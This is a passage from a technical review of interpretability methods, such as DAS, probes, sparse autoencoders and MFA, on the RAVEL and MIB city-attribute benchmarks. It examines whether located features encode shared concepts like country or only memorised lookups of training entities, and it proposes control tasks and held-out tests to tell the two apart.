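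Some Wikipedia sentences add no new context even when used as source prompts. One in *mib ravel* starts "Assandh is a city and a municipal committee" and ends by placing the city in India. The name comes first, so the activation at "Assandh" is the same as in "Assandh is in the country of". In "Stade Barema Bocoum is a multi-use stadium in Mopti, Mali", eight words come before the city, and the activation at "Mopti" can depend on all of them. To test new contexts, researchers should separate these two kinds of sentence and report the scores for the second kind alone.

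Researchers could also turn some sentences into base prompts by cutting them just before the country. *mib ravel* contains the sentence "Bródy was born in Eger, Hungary". Without its last word, it is an ordinary sentence that the model should complete with "Hungary". If researchers then replace the country feature at "Eger" with its value from a sentence about the Iranian city of Saveh, the model should write "Iran".

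The surname would still suggest Hungary, so the swap would have to overcome that evidence. To measure how much this matters, researchers could repeat the swap with a surname that suggests no country. They would also need to use only sentences that the model completes correctly without a swap, since many words other than a country can follow "Eger,". The method suits countries better than latitudes or time zones, which ordinary sentences rarely state right after a city's name.

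## Telling a memorised lookup from a stored concept

When intervening on a feature correctly changes the country a model gives for the training cities, the feature may represent country in the same way for all cities, or the search may have fitted it to those cities one by one. Scores on new cities help distinguish these cases. But a low score can have several causes besides memorisation, and some objections to located features apply even when the score is high.

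### How a linear classifier memorises

Take one activation for each of 400 training cities and write them as the rows of a matrix X, which then has 4,096 columns. To detect French cities, a linear classifier multiplies X by a column of weights w. It fits the training data perfectly if Xw = y, where y lists the labels of the cities. If the activations are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others, one solution is

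w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y

Because the 400 rows of X are linearly independent, the 400 × 400 matrix XXᵀ has an inverse, and the weights w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y satisfy Xw = y. This works for any y, so the classifier can fit 400 labels chosen by coin toss as exactly as it fits the real country labels. To cover all 158 countries, it needs one column of weights for each.

Suppose such a classifier is trained on three cities, and each activation has four numbers. The first is 1 for cities in Europe and −1 for cities in Asia. Each of the other three is 1 for one training city and 0 for every other city. The table shows the classifier's output with three sets of weights, two fitted to the cities' continents and one to labels assigned by coin toss.

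| City | Activation | Continent label | Output of (1, 0, 0, 0) | Output of (0, 1, 1, −1) | Coin-toss label | Output of (0, 1, −1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rome | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Tokyo | (−1, 0, 0, 1) | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Madrid (new) | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | none | 0 |

Both continent classifiers classify every training city correctly. The weights (1, 0, 0, 0) use the number that has the same meaning for every city, so they also work for Madrid. The weights (0, 1, 1, −1) are a lookup table with one entry per training city, and they output 0 for Madrid. You can't tell from training scores which of the two a search has found.

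Real experiments have several activations per city, because the text before the name varies. With enough of them, activations outnumber dimensions, and the formula no longer guarantees a perfect fit. But activations for the same city probably resemble each other, so a lookup learned from some templates should mostly work in others. That could explain the near-perfect probe scores that Huang and colleagues found on new templates.

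### How a swapped subspace memorises

DAS has a harder task than a probe because the swap must also change the model's output. Wide subspaces make this easier. A subspace with 512 dimensions has room for one activation from each of 400 training cities. Suppose it contains all of them. Then WᵀW leaves every training activation unchanged, I − WᵀW reduces it to zero, and the formula for the swap becomes

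new activation = 0 + source activation

Every training swap now replaces one city entirely with another, such as Paris with Tokyo. With new cities, the swap transfers only the part of the activation that lies in the subspace. A feature that contains only a list of training cities could therefore have a high Cause score on those cities and a lower one on new cities. In the entity split of the Llama2-7B data, each entity type has at most 400 training entities, and Huang and colleagues often got the best results from DAS and MDAS with 512 or 2,048 dimensions.

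Turning Paris into Tokyo changes every attribute, so the Iso score would expose this kind of memorisation. A more selective kind needs only one dimension. Let c be a direction that later layers use for the continent. Let g be a perpendicular direction along which the training cities happen to have the right values for their continents. By the counting argument, some such g exists even if the labels are random. DAS could learn the direction r = (c + g)/√2, and swapping the value along r adds

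r × (r · source − r · base)

to the base activation, where the dot gives an activation's coordinate along r. The activation therefore moves along c by an amount that depends partly on g. On training cities, g supplies the right amount. On new cities, its value is arbitrary, so the swap works only by luck. If the swap doesn't disturb the directions that later layers use for language, the Iso score can stay high. Multi-task training therefore can't rule out this kind of lookup.

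A feature's width alone is not evidence of memorisation. In the entity split, Huang and colleagues chose the feature size using development entities, so a wide feature that only memorised would probably have scored worse than a narrower one.

### Four causes of a low score on new entities

Suppose a feature works on the cities used to find it but fails on new ones. The search may have memorised those cities even though the model has a shared code for countries. Or the model may have no shared code and store the country separately for each city.

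The layer searched may also be too early. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva et al., 2023) found that the activation at the end of a name gains information about the entity over the early layers. Before then, the activation may identify Lyon without yet containing "France", so a search for the country can fit only the identities of the cities.

Finally, the correct answer may never have occurred in training. This is enough to explain why the probes scored zero on the past tenses of new verbs, so that result is not evidence for or against memorisation. Swaps can still transfer a past tense that no training example contained.

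| Cause | How to check | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The search memorised the training entities | Refit with shuffled labels; add training entities; reduce the feature's size | Shuffled labels fit familiar entities almost as well; more training entities raise the score on new ones |
| The model stores the attribute separately for each entity | Fit a feature to each new entity in some templates and test it in others | Each feature works for its own entity, but no feature transfers, whatever the layer or training set |
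| The layer is too early | Repeat the search at later layers with the same test entities | The score on new entities rises |
| The answer never occurred in training | Score familiar and unfamiliar answers separately | Only the unfamiliar answers fail |

Several causes can operate at once. An early layer, for example, encourages memorisation because there is little else there to fit. This also makes the PCA result for laureates harder to interpret. Large swaps at layer 7 transferred the country of birth to new people about 70% of the time, but they may have copied either a code for the country or the laureate's identity, from which later layers then retrieved the country. If they copied the identity, a narrow country feature could not succeed at layer 7.

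### Shuffling the labels of a probe

The standard way to measure how much a method can memorise is to give it labels that it can learn only by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, did this for probes that predict parts of speech, such as noun or adjective, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 tags used in the real task, and the word kept that tag in every sentence. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

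| Probe | Accuracy on real tags | Accuracy on random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The two probes are equally accurate on real tags, but the neural network can learn almost any tag for a familiar word. Its accuracy of 97.3 is therefore much weaker evidence that ELMo's activations represent parts of speech. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, low selectivity leaves open whether the probe used the property itself or something else in the activation.

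Hewitt and Liang also point out that a probe can learn a random tag only for words that occur in training. Similarly, if researchers give each city a random country, no method can do better than chance on new cities, so the control score there is uninformative. They should calculate it on cities used in training, placed in new templates. In RAVEL, this would show how much of the probe's accuracy on new templates could come from memorisation.

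The control must also match the suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Activations from earlier positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting the position. One control gives all activations at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 main probes scored higher than the shuffled-label control, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

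The country is a likely shortcut for predicting a city's continent. To test for this, researchers could assign each country's cities the same randomly chosen continent. A probe that identifies the country would then predict the random continent correctly even for a French city absent from training. For latitude, they could shuffle the values among cities in the same country. If a probe predicts the real latitudes more accurately than the shuffled ones, it must be using more information about a city's latitude than its country provides.

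Latitude also needs a score that reflects how far off the answers are. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) compares the error on the real task with the average error over 10 random permutations of the labels:

probe error reduction = 1 − (real error / control error)

If the average error is 4 degrees with real latitudes and 16 with permuted ones, the reduction is 0.75. A perfect probe would score 1, and a probe with the same error on both would score 0.

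High accuracy on a control task, where the labels are random, shows that a probe could have memorised the real labels, but not that it did. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe reached 74.48% on random part-of-speech tags, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones. By that measure it was the least selective of the probes, although other tests had suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that accuracy on random labels comes from the probe alone. To assign a random tag to "table", the probe must identify the word from information in the activation.

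### Arbitrary answers for swaps

*CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) adapted the control to interventions, using 29 grammatical tasks and the Pythia models, a family of open language models of different sizes. In one task, the model should continue "The author near the senators" with "is" and "The authors near the senators" with "are". Each intervention takes the model's activation on the first sentence (the base) and replaces its value along one direction with the value from the second sentence (the source). A successful swap makes the model continue the first sentence with "are". The paper measures the effect as the logarithm of the factor by which the swap multiplies the odds of the source's word against the base's word, here "are" against "is", so 0 means no effect.

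The control kept the two groups of sentences but replaced the expected words with "dog" and "give". Selectivity is the effect on the expected words minus the effect on these replacements.

| Model size | DAS effect | DAS selectivity | Probe effect | Probe selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million parameters | 3.94 | 1.84 | 1.16 | 1.38 |
| 160 million | 7.93 | 2.93 | 3.13 | 3.27 |
| 6.9 billion | 9.95 | 2.48 | 3.42 | 3.79 |

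In the largest model, the effect of DAS was almost three times that of the probe, but subtracting the control removed about three quarters of it. DAS can evidently find directions that make a model write "dog" after a singular subject, although no model learned to do that. Arora and colleagues conclude that much of the advantage of DAS comes from its access to the model's outputs during training.

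The comparison isn't quite even, because a linear probe has little opportunity to fit the control. It learns to separate the two groups of sentences and never receives the output words, so replacing those words doesn't change its direction.

This control doesn't measure the memorisation of individual entities either, because singular and plural subjects still form two real groups. For cities, the same control would replace "France" with "dog" for every French city and "Japan" with "give" for every Japanese one. DAS could use a real code for countries to sort the cities, then steer the model towards the arbitrary words. This might work on new cities too, so good results on held-out cities can't rule out such steering.

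Researchers therefore need two controls for swaps:

- To measure memorisation, they can shuffle the countries among the cities, refit the feature, and score it on familiar cities in new templates.
- To measure steering, they can rename the countries consistently, refit the feature, and score it on new cities in familiar countries.

The experiments in RAVEL include neither, so nobody knows how much of the MDAS score for new cities would survive the subtraction.

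### Changing the training set, the size and the layer

Adding training cities should help a search that has memorised, provided that the model has a shared code to find. A variation on the three-city example shows why. Suppose there are n training cities. The shared number is still 1 or −1, but each city's own number is s instead of 1. Many sets of weights fit the labels, and a penalty on large weights favours the set with the smallest sum of squares. If the shared number has weight a, each city's own number must supply the remaining 1 − a, which requires a weight of size (1 − a)/s. The sum of squares is

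a² + n(1 − a)²/s²

This is smallest when a = n/(n + s²). For a new city, the classifier can use only the shared number, so its output has size a, compared with 1 for a training city.

If the number that identifies the city is 20 times as large as the one for the continent, then s = 20. With 50 training cities, a is only 0.11, and small random differences between activations could outweigh it. The value of a rises to 0.50 with 400 cities and to 0.82 with 1,776, which is half of RAVEL's full list. If the activations had no shared number, the output for a new city would stay at 0 however many training cities the researchers added.

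Researchers can repeat the search with 50, 100, 200 and 400 training cities and score every feature on the same held-out cities. The added cities should come from countries already in the training set, because otherwise scores may rise only because more of the answers are familiar. If scores rise with the number of training cities, that suggests the search had been memorising. If they stay near zero, that suggests there is no shared code at this layer, or that even 400 cities are far too few. Huang and colleagues report results for only one size of training set.

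Reducing the size of the feature gives separate evidence of whether it stores a concept or a memorised lookup. When Hewitt and Liang restricted their linear probe to 10 dimensions, its accuracy fell from 71.2% to 64.0% on random tags but only from 97.2% to 97.0% on real ones. Reducing their neural network's hidden layer to 10 units lowered its accuracy by 12.2 points on random tags and 0.1 points on real ones. The extra capacity had mostly helped with memorising. With DAS, researchers can reduce the number of dimensions, k, step by step and compare familiar and new cities. If the Cause score falls only on familiar cities, the removed dimensions had been used for a lookup.

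A method can memorise more easily from some layers than from others. Hewitt and Liang found that accuracy on real tags was slightly higher in ELMo's first layer (97.2) than in its second (96.6), but selectivity was higher in the second (31.4 compared with 26.0). They suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which helps a probe guess their tags. Choosing the layer by accuracy on familiar words would mean picking the first. For the same reason, choosing by scores on familiar cities may lead to a layer that is too early to contain the country.

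To check whether the feature fails because answers are unfamiliar, researchers can split the existing test results by whether the answer occurred in training, without running a new search. If the feature fails equally often in both groups, unfamiliar answers can't be the main cause.

### Neurons for single entities

Some evidence suggests that models themselves use entity-specific components. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for "entity cells", single neurons in the feed-forward networks that respond to one entity.

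They chose 200 well-known entities and recorded every neuron at the last token of the name in prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". They expressed each neuron's activation relative to its usual range and ranked the neurons by the score

stability = (mean activation across prompts)² / standard deviation across prompts

The top neuron responds strongly to the entity whatever the prompt asks about. In Qwen2.5-7B, the top neuron was in the first six of 28 layers for 99% of the entities. The ranking alone is weak evidence, because it compares hundreds of thousands of neurons using only two prompts per entity, so some could look stable by chance.

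Yona and colleagues therefore tested the neurons with interventions. When they multiplied the activation of Barack Obama's neuron by −3, the model retained only about 12% of its score on facts about Obama, but over 99% of its score on facts about Donald Trump. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed an automated version of this test. For the reverse test, the researchers used 109 questions that the model could answer when the name was present. They replaced the name with "X", set the activation there to an average over entities, and switched on the entity's neuron. A correct answer was then among the model's top five next tokens for 63.3% of the questions, compared with 1.8% without the neuron or with another entity's neuron. The researchers chose the intervention strength separately for each entity, which they say may make the result too favourable.

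The neurons seem to identify the entity, not any single fact about it. The top neuron for Paris was the same when the name was in another language. A top neuron may not always be unique to one entity, though. Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid share a top neuron, and so do Troy and Helen of Troy. The names in each pair end in the same word, so the shared neuron may respond partly to that word.

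Entity cells show that a lookup can exist in the model itself and isn't always an artefact of the search. But they don't show that the model stores each city's country in a separate form. The early layers may use one neuron to recognise Paris and another to recognise Lyon, and both may lead to the same code for France at layer 16. In that case, a search in the first few layers would find only neurons that identify individual cities, while a search at layer 16 could find a feature that works for new cities.

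Researchers could test this account by activating Lyon's neuron at the placeholder "X" and measuring a country feature ten layers later. If the feature takes the value it has for other French cities, the model has converted Lyon's identity into a code shared with those cities. It is unclear whether this test would work in the models used for RAVEL and MIB. The study's seven models did not include Llama2-7B or Gemma-2, and the effects in other model families, including Llama-3.1-8B, were weaker and less consistent than in Qwen2.5-7B.

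### Subspaces that use an inactive route

Makelov and colleagues (2023) argued in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* that a swap can change the answer through a route the model doesn't normally use, even when the feature works on every city.

Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first would affect later layers, but it is 0 for every city. The second is 1 for European cities and −1 for Asian ones, but it has no effect on later layers. Paris is (0, 1) and Tokyo is (0, −1). Replacing either of Paris's numbers with Tokyo's leaves the output unchanged, because the first is 0 for both cities and the second isn't used. But suppose we instead swap the coordinate along r = (0.71, 0.71), a direction that combines the two numbers. This coordinate is 0.71 for Paris and −0.71 for Tokyo, so the swap adds −1.41 × r, or about (−1, −1), to Paris's activation. The result is (−1, 0), and because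 the first number has changed, the model may now answer "Asia".

The search would identify r as carrying the continent, but the model must get its normal answer from somewhere else, since the only number that later layers use here is the same for all cities. The result would also hold for new cities, because Rome is (0, 1) just like Paris, so success on held-out entities can't rule out this objection.

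Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under the definition Makelov and colleagues used. They also attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the features.

A feature that lies partly in a direction the output ignores isn't necessarily misleading. In the small network with two rotated inputs, described at the start, the output depends only on the sum of the two hidden neurons. The correct feature for the first input is (0.94, 0.34), which lies partly in a direction that doesn't affect this sum. Removing that part leaves the direction (0.71, 0.71), and the swap stops working properly. For example, take (1, 1) as the base and (1, 0) as the source. Both have the same first input, so swapping it should leave the output "true", and with the full feature it does. The shortened feature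 copies the source's sum of 1.28, which is below the threshold of 1.8, so the output becomes "false".

Researchers can distinguish these two examples with a different check, which sets the part that later layers use to its average over all inputs, leaves the rest unchanged, and tests whether the model still answers correctly. In the example with Paris and Tokyo, this changes nothing because that part is already 0 for every city. In the rotated network, the sum becomes 0.94 for every input, so the output is always "false", including for (1, 1). This shows that the part that later layers use contributes to the rotated network's normal answers. The check is much harder in a large language model because many later components read from the same activation, and it may be unclear which directions they don't use.

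### Maps flexible enough to fit any network

DAS and PCA use rotations, but the general theory of interchange interventions also allows non-linear maps from activations to features. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map can be non-linear, any network can match any algorithm perfectly under fairly weak assumptions. One assumption is that different inputs produce different activations, so a sufficiently flexible map can distinguish every input and assign it whatever value the algorithm requires. Another is that for each possible output, some activation produces it, so the map can also select an activation that makes the network give the required answer.

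They also tested this in practice, using flexible maps to reach 100% interchange intervention accuracy on indirect object identification, the task of naming the recipient, in language models with random weights. They could also align the task with the smallest trained Pythia models, which can't solve it. Simpler maps were enough as training progressed, which suggests that training does affect how easily researchers can find the algorithm in a model.

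Whether held-out tests answer this objection depends on the task. In indirect object identification, the prompt contains the recipient's name, and even an untrained network's activations carry information about the words in the prompt. A flexible map could learn a general rule for picking out the recipient from those activations and apply it to new names, so success on new names wouldn't show that the network itself solves the task.

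The prompt "Lyon is in the country of" does not contain the answer, and a probe trained on other cities could supply it only through clues in the spelling of the name. Consistent success on new cities would therefore be good evidence that the activations contain knowledge from the model's training. To measure the effect of spelling, researchers could train the same kind of probe on an untrained network, which has no knowledge of where cities are, and score it on the same new cities.

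Even then, the model may not use the knowledge in the way the map suggests. A flexible map could read the country from a part of the activation that later layers ignore and write the result into a part that they use. Makelov and colleagues raised the same objection to a far less powerful map. Sutter and colleagues say that linear maps avoid the problem of being able to fit any algorithm, but linear maps can still produce spurious results. Arora and colleagues found that DAS had some effect on Pythia even before the model was trained, although DAS swapped only one linear direction.

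In a 2025 paper on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues connect this dispute to an older one in philosophy. Early theories held that a physical system carries out a computation if its states can be mapped onto the computation's states. Critics argued that this is trivial, since such a mapping exists for almost any system. Geiger and colleagues instead require interventions on the system and on the computation to have matching effects, and they propose studying which mappings are acceptable in connection with generalisation and prediction. By that standard, a lookup table for 400 cities explains little, because it gives no prediction for a city outside the table.

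Generalisation can't settle every case, as an example based on the circuits in that paper shows. The example has four inputs, each 0 or 1. One circuit checks whether the first two match and whether the last two match, then outputs 1 if both checks give the same result. A second circuit also checks the first pair, but it computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, stores it, and copies it to the output. It never stores whether the last two match.

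A flexible map can still find that result in the second circuit, because the last two inputs match if and only if the stored check of the first pair equals the stored answer. If researchers treat this comparison as a variable, every intervention on it has the same effect as in the first circuit. This is true for all 16 possible inputs, so holding some out would not reveal a difference between the circuits. A linear map can't compare the two stored values, because that requires them to interact. But limiting the search to linear maps assumes that networks store information linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite several studies in which some concepts appear not to be stored that way.

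## Choosing a method and training data that generalise

Any of the common methods can end up with a lookup table of its training cities, but some make this easier than others. Before the search starts, researchers choose the kind of supervision, the training objective, the feature's size and shape, the layer and token, and the cities and templates to train on. Most evidence on how these choices affect results on new entities and new templates comes from RAVEL, because later papers rarely score the two separately.

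### Supervision

The table gives RAVEL's overall Disentangle scores for Llama2-7B, averaged over the five entity types.

| Method | Labels used in the search | New entities | New templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | None | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| PCA | Attribute values, only to choose among directions | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Attribute values, only to choose among units | 48.6 | 46.8 |
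| Adversarial probe | Attribute values | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| DBM | Answers expected after a swap | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| MDBM | Answers expected after a swap, for all attributes | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| DAS | Answers expected after a swap | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| MDAS | Answers expected after a swap, for all attributes | 60.1 | 65.6 |

A feature that does nothing would score about 48. On new entities, only the four methods trained on swaps are noticeably above that level.

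These methods have the advantage of training on what the test measures, the model's answer after a swap. A probe may rely on information that later layers ignore. But Arora and colleagues found that training on the model's answers also lets DAS steer the model towards arbitrary words, so a high DAS score needs more controls than a high probe score.

Training on swaps is also slower, because every example has to pass through the language model. Huang and colleagues needed about 50 seconds per 1,000 examples for a 128-dimensional DAS feature and 35 seconds for a mask. Their sparse autoencoder, which trained on stored activations, took about 1 second per 1,000 examples.

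MIB ranks the methods in a similar order on newer models. Averaged over the layers of Gemma-2, DAS scores 75 for a city's continent, 57 for its country and 62 for its language. A learned mask over neurons scores 66, 53 and 54, and the same mask over autoencoder units scores 64, 49 and 53. Mueller and colleagues describe DAS as a target for unsupervised methods, since it is the only one of their methods that learns its directions from the expected answers.

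A poor choice of units probably doesn't fully explain why autoencoders did badly in RAVEL. Huang and colleagues chose the units with a classifier, which might have picked ones that predict an attribute but don't affect the model's answer. But in MIB, Mueller and colleagues chose units with a mask trained on swaps, and those units still did no better than neurons.

### Labels from the model itself

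DAS usually trains towards the factually correct answer. Muratore and Mathis propose a method that uses the model's own answers instead. The researcher writes a short "semantic program", which lists the possible answers and states which of them a swap should produce. For a country feature, the list would contain the names of countries, and the rule would have two parts:

- If the base prompt asks for the country, the model's probabilities for these names should become the ones it gives for the source city.
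- If the base prompt asks for anything else, its probabilities should stay as they were.

The search then learns a linear subspace that makes the swaps follow this rule. If the model gives the wrong country for a small town, the training target is that wrong country, because that is what the activation should contain.

Muratore and Mathis compared features trained on Gemma-2's probabilities with features trained on correct answers, using school science questions with four options. They trained on 2,241 questions, 79.7% of which the model answers correctly, and tested on 589 pairs of held-out questions. In 111 of these pairs, the model answered the source question wrongly. Swapping a feature trained on the model's probabilities transferred that wrong answer in 85.9% of the 111 pairs, compared with 72.1% for a feature trained on correct answers.

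Using the model's answers as labels could make it easier to test more obscure cities. Researchers normally remove cities that the model gets wrong, which leaves mostly famous ones. With these labels, they could keep them all and test whether, for the ones it gets wrong, the feature encodes the model's wrong answer.

On MIB's city task, however, the method scored lower than DAS for every model and attribute tested, although it beat the other published methods in all but one case. Muratore and Mathis attribute the lower scores to the model's probabilities being spread over many possible answers. The comparison doesn't show how the method handles new cities or templates, because there is no documentation of how MIB's city data was split.

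### What the multi-task objective adds

Two directions might both help to change Paris's continent to Asia, while one of them also changes its language to Japanese. DAS training doesn't penalise using that direction, but MDAS training does, because its error rises if the language changes.

For new cities, the extra training raised the average Iso score from 51.3 to 89.8 and lowered the average Cause score from 73.0 to 57.1. The overall effect differs widely between entity types, as the Disentangle scores show:

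| Entity type | DAS, new entities | MDAS, new entities | DAS, new templates | MDAS, new templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 62.1 | 73.4 | 58.0 | 70.6 |
| Laureates | 55.5 | 60.8 | 46.5 | 69.2 |
| Objects | 61.1 | 60.9 | 71.5 | 73.4 |
| Occupations | 51.8 | 56.0 | 56.6 | 60.9 |
| Verbs | 51.8 | 49.5 | 53.9 | 53.8 |

For cities, MDAS is more than 11 points ahead in both tests, so the extra training clearly helps. For laureates, its lead is 22.7 points on new templates but only 5.3 on new people. For objects and verbs, the extra training makes little difference on new templates and slightly lowers the score on new entities.

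Averaged over all five types, MDAS scores 22.6 points higher than DAS on Iso for new entities, but 15.3 points lower on Cause. MDAS is therefore better for showing that a feature carries the country and little else, while DAS is better for testing whether a swap at that site can change the country at all. It is useful to run both on the same pairs.

Researchers could adjust the balance between the two goals by multiplying the error on the other attributes by a weight, using development cities to choose the weight. If the weight is too large, the search can satisfy most of the objective with a feature that has no effect.

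A swap with no effect still raises the Iso score, so researchers can also count a pair of cities as a success only if the swap changes the country and leaves the other attributes unchanged. Averaging these two conditions separately can give good scores even if the swap changes the country for some pairs and preserves the other attributes mainly in the remaining pairs.

### The size of the feature

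A larger feature usually has a higher Cause score and a lower Iso score. The formula for the swap explains why. Subtracting the source activation from both sides gives

new activation − source activation = (I − WᵀW) · (base activation − source activation)

Adding a direction to W removes one more part of this difference, so the new activation moves closer to the source activation or stays at the same distance. With all 4,096 directions, the difference is zero and the swap copies the whole source activation.

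Suppose the first direction carries 60% of the difference between Paris's and Tokyo's continents and none of the difference between their languages. The second carries the other 40% of the continent difference and 40% of the language difference. Swapping the first direction alone changes the model's answer about the continent only in prompts where 60% of the difference is enough. Swapping both changes that answer in every prompt, but it also changes the answer about the language wherever 40% of the language difference is enough.

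Huang and colleagues compared features that covered between about 1% and 50% of the available dimensions and generally found this pattern. No single size suits every attribute and method. They report that MDAS could reach high Disentangle scores with about 4% of the activation, but that 512 or 2,048 dimensions (12.5% or 50%) worked better for most attributes with the DAS-based methods. For the adversarial probe, 32 or 128 dimensions were usually enough when a linear classifier could predict the attribute accurately.

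The training objective can also limit how many neurons a mask selects. An ordinary mask needs a penalty to keep it from swapping too many neurons, but the multi-task mask generally worked better without one. Huang and colleagues explain that training the multi-task mask to preserve the other attributes already tends to keep the number of selected neurons small.

A wide feature has more room for a lookup, so researchers should choose the feature's size using development cities held out from the search. If several sizes have similar Cause and Iso scores on those cities, the smallest is the safest choice. It also supports a more specific claim, because a feature that covers half the activation hardly narrows down where the activation encodes the country.

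### Non-linear features and regions

Several newer methods change the shape of the feature as well as its size. The table compares them with MIB's older methods, each at its best layer. Leaving the activation unchanged would score about 50.

| Method | Gemma-2 continent | Gemma-2 country | Gemma-2 language | Llama-3.1 continent | Llama-3.1 country | Llama-3.1 language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
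| Whole activation | 62 | 57 | 56 | 62 | 53 | 57 |
| Mask over PCA directions | 70 | 53 | 56 | 74 | 54 | 57 |
| Mask over autoencoder units | 72 | 56 | 59 | 72 | 57 | 57 |
| Mask over neurons | 71 | 65 | 58 | 80 | 59 | 64 |
| DAS | 85 | 67 | 70 | 83 | 64 | 70 |
| DAS with tanh | – | – | – | 89 | 79 | 79 |
| DAS with a small network | – | – | – | 89 | 78 | 79 |
| Mask over MFA regions | 86 | 60 | 64 | 82 | 63 | 67 |

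One team developed the two extensions of DAS for the variable-locating track of the BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task. The simpler one passes the features through tanh, which squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1. The other adds a small neural network. Both scored far higher than DAS on Llama-3.1, with the largest gain for the country variable.

The warning by Arad and colleagues about very flexible maps may apply less here, for two reasons. First, they write that the small network is used only during training. If the swap in the test was linear again, the network could not have computed the country during the test, although it could still have influenced which directions the search found. Second, the more flexible version did no better on cities than the one with only tanh, so the gain doesn't seem to depend on the network's extra capacity.

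Neither detail rules out memorisation. The shared task used MIB's city data, so the gain may come from new pairs of familiar cities. The published scores don't establish an improvement on unseen entities or templates. The tanh version also brought no improvement over DAS on two-digit addition, where the best score for the carry was 65 with both methods.

MFA, short for mixture of factor analysers, is an older statistical method that *From Directions to Regions* applies to language models. It assumes that activations form clusters and describes each cluster by a centre and a few directions along which its members vary:

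activation ≈ μ + Wz

Here μ is the cluster's centre, the columns of W are its directions, and z gives the activation's position along them. (This W is different from the W in the swap formula.) MFA finds the clusters without labels. A mask trained on swaps then selects which centres and directions to use for an attribute.

On Gemma-2, using the centres alone gave almost the same scores for cities (86 for continent, 59 for country and 64 for language). The score for the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question fell from 80 to 39. City attributes therefore seem to depend mostly on which cluster an activation is in, while the position of the correct option also depends on where the activation lies within its cluster.

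Testing on whole held-out countries is therefore especially useful. Suppose Japanese cities have their own cluster and the researchers hold them all out of training. Nothing in the training pairs would then lead the mask to include that cluster's centre, so a swap from Tokyo could fail even though the model represents Japan well.

*From Directions to Regions* reports that MFA beat DAS on continents in both models, but the margins are too small to show this. MFA scored 85.7 and 81.6, compared with 84.2 and 81.1 for DAS. With 1,000 test examples, the standard error would be more than a point even if the examples were all independent. The two methods also weren't run on the same examples, because the MFA scores come from MIB's validation examples and the DAS scores were copied from MIB. The revised version of MIB gives DAS 85 and 83, which would put DAS ahead on Llama-3.1.

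MFA's lead over autoencoders is more convincing, at 4 to 14 points for every attribute and model. But this result also uses MIB's undocumented split, and the paper doesn't give separate scores for unseen cities or templates.

### The layer and the token

The choice of layer can matter as much as the choice of method. For the country concept in Gemma-2, DAS scores 57 on average over layers and 67 at its best layer. A mask over neurons scores 65 at its best layer, eight points above the DAS average.

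Researchers need to try several layers and should compare them on new cities, because scores on familiar cities can favour a layer that is too early. The best layer may also differ between attributes, but RAVEL's layer-by-layer results cover only the country attribute.

Fitting a 128-dimensional DAS feature to 1,000 examples at every layer and token of a ten-token prompt in Llama2-7B would take about four and a half hours for a single attribute. Starting with every fourth layer at the last token of the city's name would require only eight fits and take about seven minutes. Researchers can then use more data to search the layers next to the best one.

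The last token of the city's name is a good place to start when testing a claim about stored knowledge, because a swap at the end of the prompt may only copy an answer the model has already computed. But a name can have several tokens, and Huang and colleagues expect better methods to use the earlier ones too.

*HyperDAS* uses a second network to choose the tokens automatically and produce the subspace. On cities in Llama3-8B, its Cause score was 15 points higher than MDAS's. This gain was not measured on unseen entities, because the test cities were also in the training data. The test prompts may also have used templates from the training data.

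Testing on new templates is more important when a network chooses the token for each prompt, because the network could learn where the city's name appears in the training templates instead of learning to recognise the name. It would then choose the wrong token in a template that puts the city somewhere else. Researchers can test this by moving the name without changing the question, for example from "{E} is in the country of" to "The country that contains {E} is".

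### Varied cities and templates

Training on more cities should favour a shared code over a lookup, but Huang and colleagues tested only one size of training set. The closest experiment, by Muratore and Mathis, used multiple-choice questions, and the variable was the position of the correct option.

MIB supplies a list of pairs, each with a carefully chosen source prompt. To find out which part of the training data mattered, Muratore and Mathis changed how they chose the source prompts and kept the base prompts, feature size and number of training steps the same. The training target in these runs was the model's own probabilities.

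| Source prompts in training | Score |
|---|---|
| MIB's sources in their original pairs | 89.94 |
| MIB's sources, paired with the base prompts at random | 89.87 |
| Sources drawn from the base prompts themselves | 84.24 |
| Random pairs from all 383 suitable prompts | 90.84 |

Shuffling the pairs made almost no difference, but replacing MIB's separate sources with the 108 base prompts lowered the score by 5.63 points. Drawing on all 383 prompts raised it by more than that. So having more distinct prompts mattered much more than pairing them carefully. When Muratore and Mathis gave DAS the same sources and the same amount of training, it performed about as well as their own method. Some of the differences between methods in published tables may therefore come from the training data.

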